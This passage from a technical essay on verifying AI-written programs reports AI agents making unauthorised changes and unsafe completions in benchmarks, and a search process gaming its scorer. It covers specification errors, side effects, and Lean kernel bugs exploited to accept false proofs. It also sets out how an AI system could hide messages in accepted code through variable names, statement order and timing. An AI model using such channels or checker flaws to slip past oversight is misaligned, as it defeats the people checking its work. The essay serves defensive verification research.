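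The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced a specification that passed every case on 77.8% of the problems, compared with 57.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and 51.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Three open-weight models succeeded on about a quarter or less, partly because many of their specifications did not compile. All of these models now have successors, so the percentages are a floor for current systems. When Agarwal and colleagues counted only the cases that a specification should accept, GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 77%. Its score fell to 58% when they added the cases that a specification should reject, a difference that testing with only correct examples would have missed.

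Models also wrote specifications that excluded correct answers. For one problem, Gemini wrote such a complicated condition on overlapping intervals that it excluded valid answers, while Claude found a simpler condition that worked. In a textbook example, the task is to find a number in a sorted array, but a faulty specification requires each element to be strictly larger than the one before, which excludes the valid array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30.

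The difficulty of the underlying problems does not explain most of these failures. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that had one correct output for each input and for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification. The same model wrote a working Python program for 153 of them. Evidently, a model can solve a problem without being able to state what makes an answer correct.

The meaning of "unsound" varies across these papers. Agarwal and colleagues call a specification unsound when it accepts wrong outputs. Huang and colleagues call that fault incompleteness. Ma and colleagues do too, and they use "unsound" for a specification that correct code cannot satisfy.

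### Restating the specification without seeing the requirement

All the tests so far need concrete cases. A user could instead show a language model the English requirement and the formal specification and ask whether they match. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications this way. It approved 49 (about 26%) of 191 specifications that the concrete cases had shown to be faulty.

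Amster and colleagues think the requirement misleads the judge, because a model that has just read "sort a list" is primed to find sorting in the specification. Their tool, claimcheck, therefore uses two models. The first translates the specification into plain English without seeing the requirement, and the second checks whether that translation and the requirement mean the same thing. In one of their examples, the requirement is to remove the front element of an array, but the specification removes the last one instead. The first model described the result as all elements except the last, and the second detected the mismatch.

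Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs in four formal languages. They made about a third of these pairs by rewriting a specification without changing its meaning, because mismatched pairs are usually made by damaging good ones, and a judge could otherwise score well just by spotting signs of editing. The score is the average of the share of matching pairs that the judge accepts and the share of mismatched pairs that it rejects, so a judge that accepts every pair scores 50%.

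A single model shown both texts scored between 79.6% and 84.0%, depending on the language, while claimcheck scored between 87.9% and 93.1%. Claimcheck's instructions include a list of harmless rewrites, and giving the single model the same list raised its score to between 83.0% and 88.9%, so the list explains part of the improvement. Letting the first model see the requirement lowered claimcheck's score by 0.8 to 3.0 points because claimcheck caught fewer mismatches. This supports the explanation that seeing the requirement biases whoever reads the specification.

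Most of claimcheck's average gain came from raising fewer false alarms. In Lean it caught 88.4% of the mismatches, while the single model with the list caught 95.9%. A false alarm wastes some of the user's time, but a missed mismatch can lead people to rely on a false guarantee, so the simpler method may be the better choice for someone deciding whether to trust a Lean specification. Stronger judges also have less to gain. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash already scored between 91.4% and 94.8% on its own, and a variant of the two-step method scored within a point of what the same model achieved with the list alone.

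The test pairs were also fairly easy, because all of the specifications were short and, in two of the four languages, most of the mismatched ones stated the opposite of the requirement. The blind translation is still useful apart from these scores, because it lets a user who cannot read Lean compare two English texts without relying on a second model. However, a smooth translation of LC0033 could easily revert to "contains each number of the input once" and hide the fault.

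### Looking for an input that separates two accepted programs

If two programs pass the same check but return different answers for some input, the check doesn't determine the answer for that input, and the user can decide whether it should. With LC0033, a correct routine and the one that returns nothing give different answers even for the list containing only the number 1. The user only has to say which of two small answers is right, without understanding either program. The method fails when both programs reflect the same misunderstanding, and a difference is harmless when the user doesn't mind which answer is returned.

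Ma and colleagues used this idea to measure how much ordinary tests miss. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote patches for the 500 software issues, and 85.0% of them passed the hidden test suites. Other models then looked for inputs on which each passing patch behaved differently from the project developers' own patch. A new test counted only if the developers' patch passed it and Claude's failed. With these tests added, Claude's patches passed for only 58.2% of the issues.

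The difference, 26.8%, is a share of all 500 issues, although the paper describes it as the share of test-passing patches that the search overturned. The search overturned about 134 of the 425 patches that had passed the tests, or 31.5%. Some of these may not be errors in the usual sense, because a bug report often leaves details open and the developers' patch settles them in only one of several reasonable ways. But even if many of the 134 are such cases, passing the tests was much weaker evidence than it appeared.

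Ma and colleagues then gave Claude a formal specification that they had already checked. The share of patches that passed the hidden tests rose from 85.0% to about 95%, averaged over three verification systems. That share fell by only 0.9 points when they also required a proof and agreement among judges that the proved program matched the patch. When Claude got the specification in structured English instead, 97.8% of its patches passed the tests, but only 80.0% survived the search for separating inputs.

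Ma and colleagues conclude that only formal specifications close the gap. The evidence supports a more cautious claim, because the two groups were tested differently. The formal group had to prove its programs against the specification, while the other group's patches were searched for differences in behaviour from the developers' patch. A proof covers every input, as the paper points out, but only for the behaviour that the specification describes, whereas the search could use any behaviour in which the patches differed. Running the same search on the formally verified patches would make the comparison fairer.

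The benefit also depended on who wrote the specification. When Claude was required to write its own before solving the issue, between 83.8% and 85.6% of its patches passed the tests, no real improvement on 85.0%. In a separate experiment, three model judges audited the specifications Claude wrote and passed only 56% of them. By far the most common fault was leaving out part of the behaviour the issue asked for, which happened in 42.5% of cases. Even among issues Claude solved, the judges failed about half of the specifications. A system's proof that its program meets a specification it wrote itself should therefore count for little until someone else has tested that specification.

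### Why these tests cannot certify a match

Ma and colleagues put their specifications through many of these tests and still state that nothing can guarantee that a specification matches an informal intention. More tests would not change this, because a proof of equivalence needs a formal statement on both sides, and the intention is informal. Writing the intention down formally for comparison produces another specification, which might also fail to match the intention.

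A failed test proves that the specification is faulty, as when it accepts the empty list and the user says that this is wrong. But a specification that rejects a hundred wrong answers may still accept another. Codeforces problems are a favourable case, because the site has its own program for judging answers and years of attempts to break solutions. Most users have neither, and researchers disagree about whether anyone could write an adequate specification of safety in the physical world.

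For a small task, a user can sometimes go further than testing. A prover can confirm, for example, that the full sorting specification allows only one list for each input. LC0033 would have failed this check because it allows eight lists for the input 3, 1, 3, 2. But a specification that mistakenly required descending order would pass. The proof shows that the specification leaves no choice in the returned list, but a person still has to look at an example or two to see that it is the right list.

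Sometimes the user has no settled intention for the specification to match. Ordinary computer arithmetic gives 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004. If a user's list contains both that number and 0.3, they are not duplicates under the specification, since they differ. Many users will never have considered whether the routine should treat them as duplicates, and they would have to decide before anyone could say whether the specification is right.

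## Finding effects the specification does not mention

Even if the user has decided what counts as a duplicate and the sorting specification allows only the correct list for each input, testing the returned list won't reveal side effects such as a leftover temporary file.

### What a condition on the result leaves open

Many program proofs establish a statement of the form {*P*} *C* {*Q*}, called a Hoare triple after Tony Hoare. It means that if condition *P* holds before program *C* runs, condition *Q* holds afterwards. For the sorting routine, *P* requires *xs* to be a list of numbers, and *Q* consists of the two conditions on the returned list *ys*.

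When the routine finishes, the machine's state includes much more than the lists *xs* and *ys*, but only those two lists determine whether the state satisfies *Q*. The same proof would therefore hold for a routine that also created an extra file or deleted the user's photographs.

*Q* also sets no limit on running time. A simple quicksort takes the first number in a list, divides the rest into smaller and larger numbers, and sorts each group the same way. If the list is already in order, the group of smaller numbers is always empty, and the routine makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons for *n* distinct numbers. For a million numbers that is about 500 billion comparisons, while merge sort needs at most about 20 million. A system could write a routine that is slow only on lists with some rare pattern, and anyone who knew the pattern could stall a service that used the routine.

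Someone writing a specification can limit running time if they think of it. *Keel* (2026) presents a proof checker that runs inside an operating-system kernel, along with a proof that each of the checker's functions has bounded running time. But nobody can list every unwanted effect in advance, so it is easier to list the few things that may change and forbid all other changes.

### Frame conditions and the frame rule

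A frame condition is a clause in a specification that forbids changes to anything outside a stated list. In Dafny, it is written with the keyword `modifies`, so a method that sorts an array *a* in place must declare `modifies a`. The verifier then allows the method to change only *a* and anything the method itself created, and applies the same limits to any other method it calls. A method without the clause cannot change any existing object, so a method that returns a new list doesn't need one.

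The clause also lets callers conclude that whatever they knew about another array *b* before the call is still true afterwards, provided that *b* isn't a second name for *a*. Programs often have several names for the same piece of memory, and ruling this out for every pair of objects takes many extra conditions.

Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, builds this separateness into its notation. *P* ∗ *R* means that memory divides into two parts that do not overlap, with *P* true of one part and *R* true of the other. The frame rule then allows this step:

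from {*P*} *C* {*Q*}, infer {*P* ∗ *R*} *C* {*Q* ∗ *R*},

as long as *C* does not assign to a variable that *R* mentions. It works for the following reason:

1. To prove {*P*} *C* {*Q*} in this logic, one has to show that *C* runs without error in a memory that contains only what *P* describes. Reading or writing any other existing cell counts as an error.
2. Now add a separate piece of memory that satisfies *R*. *C* could run without it, so *C* does not touch it.
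3. *R* therefore still holds when *C* finishes.

A proof that the sorting routine is correct when memory holds only the list it sorts therefore also shows that the routine leaves every other data structure alone, without naming any of them.

Both methods cover memory as the programming language describes it. By default, a Dafny method can print text to the screen without declaring that it does. In Lean, a function's type shows whether it may open files, so within the logic an ordinary function from lists to lists cannot open one. But Lean's `implemented_by` attribute makes the compiler run a different function from the one in the proof, and Lean does not require a proof that the two agree. A user who receives a verified Lean file should search it for `implemented_by`.

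### Limiting and recording what a program does

The user can run the routine in a process that has no access to files or the network, instead of proving that it leaves files alone. Any attempt to write a temporary file then fails, regardless of what the proof covers. This works well for sorting because the routine needs only its input and somewhere to put the result.

Programs that must act on the outside world are harder to confine. Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026), in *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*, consider device drivers, which operating systems use to control hardware such as disks. They note that a proof fails silently when one of its assumptions is false, and that a bad write to a disk cannot be undone. They would therefore let an AI-written driver only propose commands, which a fixed intermediary checks and carries out. In their example, the operating system requests a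 write starting at block 100, and the driver proposes block 200. Block 200 is a legal address and the data comes from the right place, so memory protection would not stop the write. The intermediary compares the proposed command with the original request and rejects it because the block numbers differ.

This position paper includes no implementation or measurements. Hu and colleagues exclude timing channels and specification errors from their guarantee, and a driver that does nothing would also satisfy it.

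In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, Metere (2026) proposes a similar restriction for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an AI agent loads when it needs them. Each skill declares its capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network. A program then analyzes the scripts without running them to find every kind of effect they could have, and rejects the skill if any falls outside the declaration. While the agent works, a second check compares its tool requests with the same list. The weakness is that the guarantee covers only kinds of effect. If a skill is allowed to write files, the proof does not show that it writes only the files the user wanted. A skill can also declare more than it needs, which Metere accepts because anyone can see the excess.

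A user can also look for effects without deciding in advance which ones to look for, by recording the contents of every file before and after running the routine and listing the differences. This requires no understanding of the routine, but it misses files that the routine creates and then deletes, and anything it sends to another machine. A log of every write and network connection would catch both. Other programs also change files between the two recordings, so the user may need an identical machine that does not run the routine, to see which changes would have happened anyway.

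### Counting the side effects of AI agents

An agent that handles someone's email is supposed to change things, so a list of its changes is not enough to identify side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore defines each of its 201 office tasks by two lists, one of conditions the final state must meet and one of changes the request authorises. A program replays every change the agent made and reports any that are not on the second list. In one task, the user asks to move a review meeting to 11 am. An agent that moves the meeting but also sends invitations to the outside partners has completed the task and made a change the user did not authorise.

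Eleven models attempted every task once. They met the goal in 89.2% of runs and made an unauthorised change in 15.2%. In 45 of the tasks, the request was ambiguous, for instance because two emails matched it, and the agent was supposed to ask which one the user meant. These tasks had no conditions to meet, so every run on them counted as meeting the goal. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change (95% interval 2.2% to 6.4%). This is a better estimate of how often successful runs include such a change than the 12.8% across all tasks, which includes the runs that counted as successful automatically.

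In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, success at the task was a poor guide to a model's side effects. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met almost the same share of goals, 87.6% and 88.1%, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. The paper counts breaches of permission whether or not they do harm. Its tasks contained deliberate traps, so the rates do not carry over to ordinary office work, and newer models have since replaced both models.

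*OSGuard* (2026) reports a higher rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating a desktop computer. The study added hazards that the original success test does not cover to tasks the model could already complete. The model still reached the goal every time, but it did so unsafely in 37.8% of runs. When a second model reviewed each action, unsafe completions fell to 33.3%. Safe completions stayed at 62.2% because the reviewer corrected one unsafe run but stopped another run that had been going well. The percentages fit a total of 45 runs, which would mean two fewer unsafe completions.

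*ANI-Gamut* (2026) calls it a "dangerous success" when an agent configuring a computer network sets up the new service but damages an existing one. It argues that an agent fit for real networks should cause damage in only about one run in 100,000. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 300,000 runs without damage, far more than the 201 runs per model in the office benchmark. In July 2026, agents under evaluation affected outside systems that their score did not measure.

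### Penalties during training

Developers can also try to discourage side effects while they train a system. Instead of rewarding it with *R*, its success at the task, they use

*R* − β*D*,

where *D* measures how far the world has moved from some baseline, and β sets how much this matters. The hope is that *D* will discourage effects that nobody thought to list. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, cites a well-known proposal of this kind by Krakovna and colleagues, *Penalizing Side Effects using Stepwise Relative Reachability*. In that proposal, *D* grows when the system's actions put states out of reach that it could otherwise still have reached, so breaking something costs more than moving it.

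Choosing the baseline is hard. If it is the state of the world at the start, the system is penalized for changes it did not cause. When another program adds lines to a log file, for example, the system can improve its score by blocking that program. Developers could instead compare the world with what it would have been if the system had never acted, but this can give the system a reason to undo its own work. Suppose its task is to save a file that a cleanup program is about to delete. Without the system the file would be gone, so after receiving the reward for saving it, the system can lower its penalty by deleting it.

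The "stepwise" baseline in the title avoids this by resetting at each step to what would happen if the system did nothing from then on. A file it has already saved is then part of the baseline, so the system no longer gains by deleting it. But an action may take effect much later, as when a system schedules a program to run overnight. To count that effect, the training method has to predict each action's consequences, using a model that may itself leave something out.

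### Effects outside the model

A frame condition protects only what the model contains, and Millen's model of an operating-system kernel had no disk quota. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes a stranger case, in which an automated search exploited an omission no one had noticed.

Layzell wanted to build a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular alternating signal, without the capacitors engineers normally use to set the timing. He gave an evolutionary algorithm ten transistors and a board of programmable switches to connect them. The algorithm physically built each candidate circuit, scored its output, and bred new candidates from the best ones. Since transistors rarely start to oscillate by chance, he also rewarded strong output, even if it was only noise.

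Half of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was faint and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They seem to have been amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial, and the signals were steady enough during each 2-millisecond measurement to earn a good score.

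The scoring program measured a voltage, and the experimenters assumed that the circuit itself generated the signal. Other evolved circuits also depended on the laboratory. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because current flowed through it to ground, and some stopped oscillating when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In these cases the surroundings affected the circuit, whereas in a side effect the circuit affects its surroundings, but a model without radio waves would show neither. Testing in simulation would not have helped, because experimenters simulate only what they think is relevant, as Bird and Layzell observe.

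For the sorting routine, neither *Q* nor a `modifies` clause covers the processor's power draw, which, like the running time, can depend on the numbers in a confidential list. The compiled program can also leave those numbers in memory, even if the source code overwrites the list with zeros before it finishes. An optimising compiler may remove that step because nothing reads the zeros, and the returned list will still be correct.

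Hardware can break the assumption behind the frame rule. In some memory chips, repeatedly reading the same rows can flip bits in neighbouring rows, a fault known as Rowhammer. A program can therefore change data it never writes to, even though the logic treats the rows as separate pieces of memory.

Engineers can, with extra work, add a clock or a more detailed processor to a model, but nobody knows how to model the person who reads the output. An engineer could easily write a clause in English requiring that the proof leave the reader's opinions unchanged, but it would be impossible to check. Christiano's hypothetical proof containing a threat would satisfy every frame condition in this section. The user's only protection is to limit who reads the file and how much of it they read.

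### Faults in the trusted base

A verification result also depends on its trusted base, which is everything assumed to be correct: the proof checker, the compiler, the hardware and the stated assumptions. If any of these is wrong, a program with an accepted proof may still misbehave.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep data consistent across several servers and have machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs through code review and testing.

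| Where the fault lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code linking the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | A server erased its old backup before it had safely saved the new one |
| Specification | 2 | A test compared the wrong variable and could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | Two faults could let incorrect programs pass |
| The verified protocols | 0 | |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the linking code made servers crash or hang. In one, a function generated from verified code ran out of memory when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The function behaved as proved, but the proof did not cover memory use.

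The second specification fault concerned IronFleet, whose code recognises duplicate requests and ignores them. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that their definition of correctness had never included ignoring duplicate requests.

The zero in the last row is the most encouraging result, since the researchers spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for protocol bugs. They also conclude that the faults lie at the border between verified and unverified code, not deeper in the operating system, but the evidence for that is weaker because the study excluded bugs in the operating system, the verifier and the hardware.

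*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a more recent test that did find a fault beneath the program's own code. The program was lean-zip, a file-compression tool that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. A Claude agent attacked it with more than 105 million malformed or random inputs, after the proofs had been removed so that the agent would not assume the code was safe. The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. That error meant a 156-byte file could cause a write beyond the allocated memory. A second fault, which crashed the program, was in the code for reading archive files, which nobody had written a proof for.

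Faults in the proof checker are more serious, because they can make a false statement pass. Lean's kernel is the program that makes the final check of every step in a proof. On July 22, 2026, Lean (2026) released version 4.32.1 to fix a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. According to the postmortem quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance, and Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving a report of the bug.

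Openwall (2026) reports that the proof also passed nanoda, an independently written checker. Nanoda did not have the kernel bug, but it had an unrelated one, and Kumar had demonstrated that a single proof could exploit both, according to Lean's (2026) notes on version 4.32.2. Two independent checkers are unlikely to make the same mistake by accident, but someone who knows a weakness in each can write one proof that passes both.

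Lean 4.34.0, released in September 2026, closed three more ways to prove a falsehood, all reported by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI using the company's internal models. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), nanoda catches the known exploits of one but accepted a false proof based on another. The third corrupted a counter in Lean's runtime and did not affect checkers built without that runtime. A second checker would therefore have helped in two of the three cases. All three require deliberately constructed input, according to the notes, so they matter only for proofs from an untrusted source. Proofs from a powerful AI system fall into that category.

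A kernel can also be sound while the code around it is wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a nonsensical proof of that theorem because of a flaw in a function that extracts part of a text. According to the Lean project, the compiled function did not match its description in Lean's logic.

Ordinary use may not reveal faults in a checker. *Keel* reports 13 bugs in an existing checker called BCF, found while building a new one. BCF had accepted 7.2% of the proof steps in the files from its own evaluation without checking them. Many correct proofs use these steps, and a checker that skips a correct step still gives the right answer.

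Verification can reduce the number of components that must be trusted. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) proves a theorem about every byte of the compiled kernel of xv6, a small operating system, so the result does not depend on the compiler being correct. It still depends on the proof checker and on a model of the processor and attached devices. The work took 102 days, with AI agents helping to write the proofs. It uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, one in the processor model, and one in a tool that translates the model into Lean.

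Even a checker without bugs would rest on the unproved assumption that its logic is consistent. Suppose the logic proves that no run of a program breaks some rule. If this were false, some run would break the rule, and the logic could prove that too by calculating the run step by step, which would give a contradiction. As *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) explains, such a proof can therefore be trusted if the logic is consistent, but a consistent logic with enough arithmetic to express these proofs cannot prove its own consistency. Inconsistency is a remote worry compared with the Lean faults of 2026, which were all in the software, not the logic.

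## Measuring how much choice the check leaves

Even if the proof checker has no bugs and the sorting routine affects nothing except the list it returns, the AI system still chooses among all the files the checker would accept, and it could choose one that carries a message. The number of acceptable files limits how long that message can be.

### The log₂ N bound

Suppose the check accepts exactly *N* outputs for a task, and the sender and receiver can agree on any code in advance.

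1. The receiver sees one accepted output and looks it up in the code. Each output stands for one message, so the receiver can end up with at most *N* different messages.
2. A message of *k* bits is one of 2ᵏ possibilities. A sender who wants to be able to send any of them needs a separate output for each, so 2ᵏ ≤ *N*.
3. Taking logarithms gives *k* ≤ log₂ *N*.

If the system can choose only between one merge sort and one insertion sort, *N* is 2 and the limit is one bit. If *N* is 1, there is no choice and the limit is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Any larger *N* leaves some room for a hidden message. Three options raise the limit to about 1.58 bits, and a sender can use the fractional bit by spreading a message over several files. Five files with three options each allow 243 combinations, enough for seven whole bits.

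The bound holds no matter how capable the sender is or what encryption it uses. Counting every file the check accepts is difficult, but if *N* includes them all, it already covers any that only a more capable sender could write.

A refusal counts as an output because the receiver can notice it. Metere includes refusals when bounding how much an agent can reveal through its tool requests. If a skill declares ten capabilities, each request either names one of them or gets refused, so it has 11 possible outcomes and can reveal at most about 3.46 bits.

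Bits add across outputs because the numbers of options multiply. Eight such requests allow 11⁸ sequences, about 214 million, which is 27.7 bits. This counts only which capability the agent asks for. A request to write a file also contains a file name and the text to write, which can carry far more bits to anyone who sees them.

### Mutual information

Capacity is the most that a choice could carry. Mutual information measures how much a particular system's outputs reveal about a particular secret. It is the average number of bits by which seeing the output reduces someone's uncertainty about the secret. For a secret *S* and an output *Y*,

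*I*(*S*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *S*).

Here *H*(*Y*), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the output is, and *H*(*Y* | *S*) measures how unpredictable it remains to someone who knows the secret. If there are *N* possible outputs, *H*(*Y*) is at most log₂ *N*, with equality when all are equally likely. Since *H*(*Y* | *S*) cannot be negative, the mutual information is also at most log₂ *N*.

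Suppose the secret is whether a company plans to sell a division, and both answers are equally likely. A system that delivers a merge sort for yes and an insertion sort for no reveals one bit. If it instead picks the sort by coin toss, its files vary just as much but reveal nothing. If it follows the yes/no rule three times out of four and delivers the other sort the rest of the time, the file reveals only 0.19 bits, even though a reader who knows the rule would guess right 75% of the time.

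Processing an output cannot add information about the secret. If the user strips the comments from the file, the shorter file may reveal less than the original, but never more.

### Counting the options in the sorting routine

The full sorting specification allows one returned list for each input, so *N* is 1 and the choice of list carries 0 bits. A reader does learn something about the input from the list, but the user asked for that. Under the faulty specification LC0033, an input with *d* distinct numbers has 2ᵈ acceptable answers, so the choice of list could carry *d* bits, or 1,000 bits for a thousand distinct numbers.

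The count should treat two accepted answers as different if the receiver can tell them apart. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009) describes a program that represents "true" by any odd number and "false" by any even number. The specification treats all odd numbers as the same value, but someone who sees the number itself can read more than one bit from it. The sorting routine has a similar problem in Python, where 1 and 1.0 are equal. A check that uses ordinary equality accepts either form, so each whole number in the returned list could carry a bit.

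*N* can also depend on the input. Jaeger and Hardin specify a function that returns the first element of a list, but they don't specify what it returns for an empty list. A program can then return a secret number for an empty list and still be proved to meet the specification. A sorting specification that assumed a non-empty list would leave the same gap.

Even when the specification is strict, the system can write the source code in many ways. Suppose the file contains 20 variables, each with its own set of eight names that a reader would find harmless, and ten statements that can appear in any order, such as lemmas that don't rely on one another. Suppose also that the user accepts an answer at any time within ten minutes, so the system can choose any of 600 seconds in which to respond.

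| Choice | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Returned list | 1 | 0 |
| Names of 20 variables | 8²⁰ | 60 |
| Order of 10 statements | 10! = 3,628,800 | 21.8 |
| Second of delivery | 600 | 9.2 |

If every combination is acceptable, the file can carry about 82 bits, or about 91 if the time of delivery is also used to carry information. At seven bits per character, that is enough for 11 characters of text, or 13 with the delivery time. The 16 digits of a payment card take about 53 bits, or about 70 with an expiry date and a three-digit security code, so all of it would fit in the file. A 128-bit encryption key would need two files.

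These figures are upper limits for the choices in the table, and a real message may be much shorter. The receiver must know the code or be able to work it out, as Fable and Astra often did with each other's pictures. The system can also reveal only secrets it has had access to. Noise lowers the figures further. For example, if network delays mean that the receiver can tell the delivery time only to within ten seconds, the 600 options shrink to 60, and the 9.2 bits to 5.9.

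A sender who wants to look ordinary can hide less information. Suppose programmers choose one of the eight names 65% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. A sender who keeps those proportions can hide only about 1.9 bits per variable, or about 38 bits in total instead of 60. Statistical tests push a careful sender towards this lower figure, but they don't reduce the hidden information to zero.

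The table is also incomplete, because it leaves out the comments, the spacing, the sorting method and the structure of the proof. The file's size gives a safe upper limit, since a file of 10,000 bytes can carry at most 80,000 bits. The true capacity is between 82 and 80,000 bits. Using log₂ *N* as a guarantee therefore requires overcounting *N*, because overlooking a single choice makes the guarantee false.

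### Comparing pairs of runs

No test that examines the delivered file can reject choices that depended on a secret without also rejecting harmless systems.

Suppose two files, *f* and *g*, are both acceptable, and a secret is either 0 or 1. A system that always delivers *f* reveals nothing about the secret, and neither does one that always delivers *g*. A system that delivers *f* when the secret is 0 and *g* when it is 1 leaks the secret. But its run with secret 0 and file *f* also occurs in the first harmless system, and its run with secret 1 and file *g* also occurs in the second. A test that examines one run at a time and passes both harmless systems must therefore pass the leaky one, even if the tester knows the secret.

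The leaky system violates noninterference, the requirement that changing a secret must not change what an observer sees. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced it in 1982 for computers shared by users with different security clearances. SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, says that one security domain does not interfere with another if no action in the first can influence the outputs the second later receives.

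*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) distinguishes requirements of this kind from ordinary ones. A trace is the record of one execution. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system has the property if all its traces are in the set. Both conditions on the sorting routine are trace properties, because anyone can check them on a single run. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by the set of its traces. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, because whether one trace is acceptable depends on which other traces the system can produce.

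A requirement that response time average less than one second over all runs is another hyperproperty, since a single slow run doesn't violate it. Every information-flow policy that Clarkson and Schneider examined was a hyperproperty and not a trace property. They don't claim that this holds for all such policies, because researchers haven't agreed on what counts as an information-flow policy.

For some hyperproperties, two runs are enough to expose a violation. An ordinary verifier can then do the work by a method called self-composition:

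1. Make a second copy of the program and rename all its variables.
2. Assume that the public variables start with the same values in both copies, while the secrets may differ.
3. Prove that the public variables still have the same values when both copies finish.

This turns a requirement about pairs of runs into an ordinary requirement on one larger program. Suppose the sorting routine runs inside a service that also stores a password. The two copies would get the same list to sort but different passwords, and the proof would have to show that they return the same result. The full sorting specification already guarantees this because it allows only one correct output for each list. The method also works for requirements on more than two runs. If a system splits a secret into *k* shares and must never reveal all of them across its runs, the prover needs *k* copies.

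The AI system that wrote the routine is harder to test. A user could send the same request twice, changing only the secret it contains, and compare the two files. But a language model picks its words partly at random, so the files may differ for reasons unrelated to the secret. If the user can fix the random numbers, a difference shows that the secret had some influence, though not that anyone encoded a message. Otherwise the user has to send both requests many times and compare how often each file appears with each secret.

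Knowing only how often each file appears overall isn't enough. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an assistant reads a private record and reports which of 16 equally likely routes an incident should take. Each message also has one spare bit. An honest sender sets that bit by tossing a coin, while a leaky sender sets it to a private fact that is true of half the records on each route.

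Both senders produce every message equally often, and both always name the right route. If each message concerns a new record, an observer cannot tell the senders apart from any number of messages. But each message from the honest sender reveals 4 bits about the record, all of which the task needs, while each message from the leaky sender reveals 5. An observer who also knew the private fact could identify the sender from one message 75% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

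Pandey and colleagues also prove when an observer can work out the total leakage from how often each message appears for each route. Each route must determine either the message, which leaves the sender no choice, or everything else in the record, which leaves the sender no further secret to reveal.

### The refinement paradox

Programmers often start from a specification that leaves choices open and then settle those choices in a program. They say that the program refines the specification if the specification allows everything the program can do. The sorting file refines the user's request, which accepts any correct routine with a valid proof.

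In an example from *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (Cock, 2012), a hidden variable *h* contains a secret bit, and the specification allows a visible variable *l* to be either 0 or 1. The program that sets *l* equal to *h* is a valid refinement, because *l* is always 0 or 1, but it reveals the whole secret. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) traces this observation to Jeremy Jacob in 1989 and cites Carroll Morgan for its name, the refinement paradox.

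Jaeger and Hardin build more practical cases in B, a formal method that engineers have used for safety systems. In one, an operation may return true or false. A malicious developer refines it into a program that returns one binary digit of a private key per call, starting with the last. After 128 calls, the caller has a 128-bit key, and every answer has met the specification.

Another of Jaeger and Hardin's cases resembles the sorting routine. An operation may list a computer's accounts in any order. The developer's version lists them in ascending order if the administrator's password, read as a number, is below some guess, and in descending order otherwise. By halving the range with each guess, an attacker could find a 64-bit password in 64 calls. They point out that requiring ascending order would close this channel. But the program could still leak the result by waiting 10 time units for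 one answer and 20 for the other, since refinement in B ignores running time.

Jaeger and Hardin think, with some reason, that "paradox" may be too strong a word. Refinement preserves what the specification requires of each result, while confidentiality concerns how the program arrived at it. The surprise comes from reading "0 or 1" as "0 or 1, regardless of the secret". Someone who asks an AI system for any correct routine can easily make the same mistake, because the request leaves the system free to base its choice on confidential data.

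One way to avoid the paradox is to write a security requirement that still holds after the program is refined. Generalized noninterference, the usual form of noninterference for programs with open choices, can fail after refinement because it requires only that each public result be possible with each secret. *Hyper Hoare Logic* (2023) gives the example of a program that adds an arbitrary whole number *y* to a secret *h* and publishes the sum. Any secret could produce any sum, so the program meets the requirement and nobody can learn anything certain about *h*. But if a developer always sets *y* = 0, the program publishes the secret itself.

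Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement is safe for exactly those hyperproperties that still hold after any of a system's possible runs are removed. Generalized noninterference can fail after refinement, because it may depend on a run that the developer removes. Observational determinism still holds, because it requires that whatever the public can see depends only on public inputs, and removing runs cannot create a new difference. For an observer who knows those inputs, observational determinism amounts to *N* = 1.

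Cock's solution keeps the choice but fixes its probabilities. If the specification requires a fair coin toss instead of allowing either value, a program that copies the secret no longer refines the specification. To prove this, the verifier needs a formal account of how the program makes its choice. Nobody has such an account of how a large language model picks among correct sorting routines.

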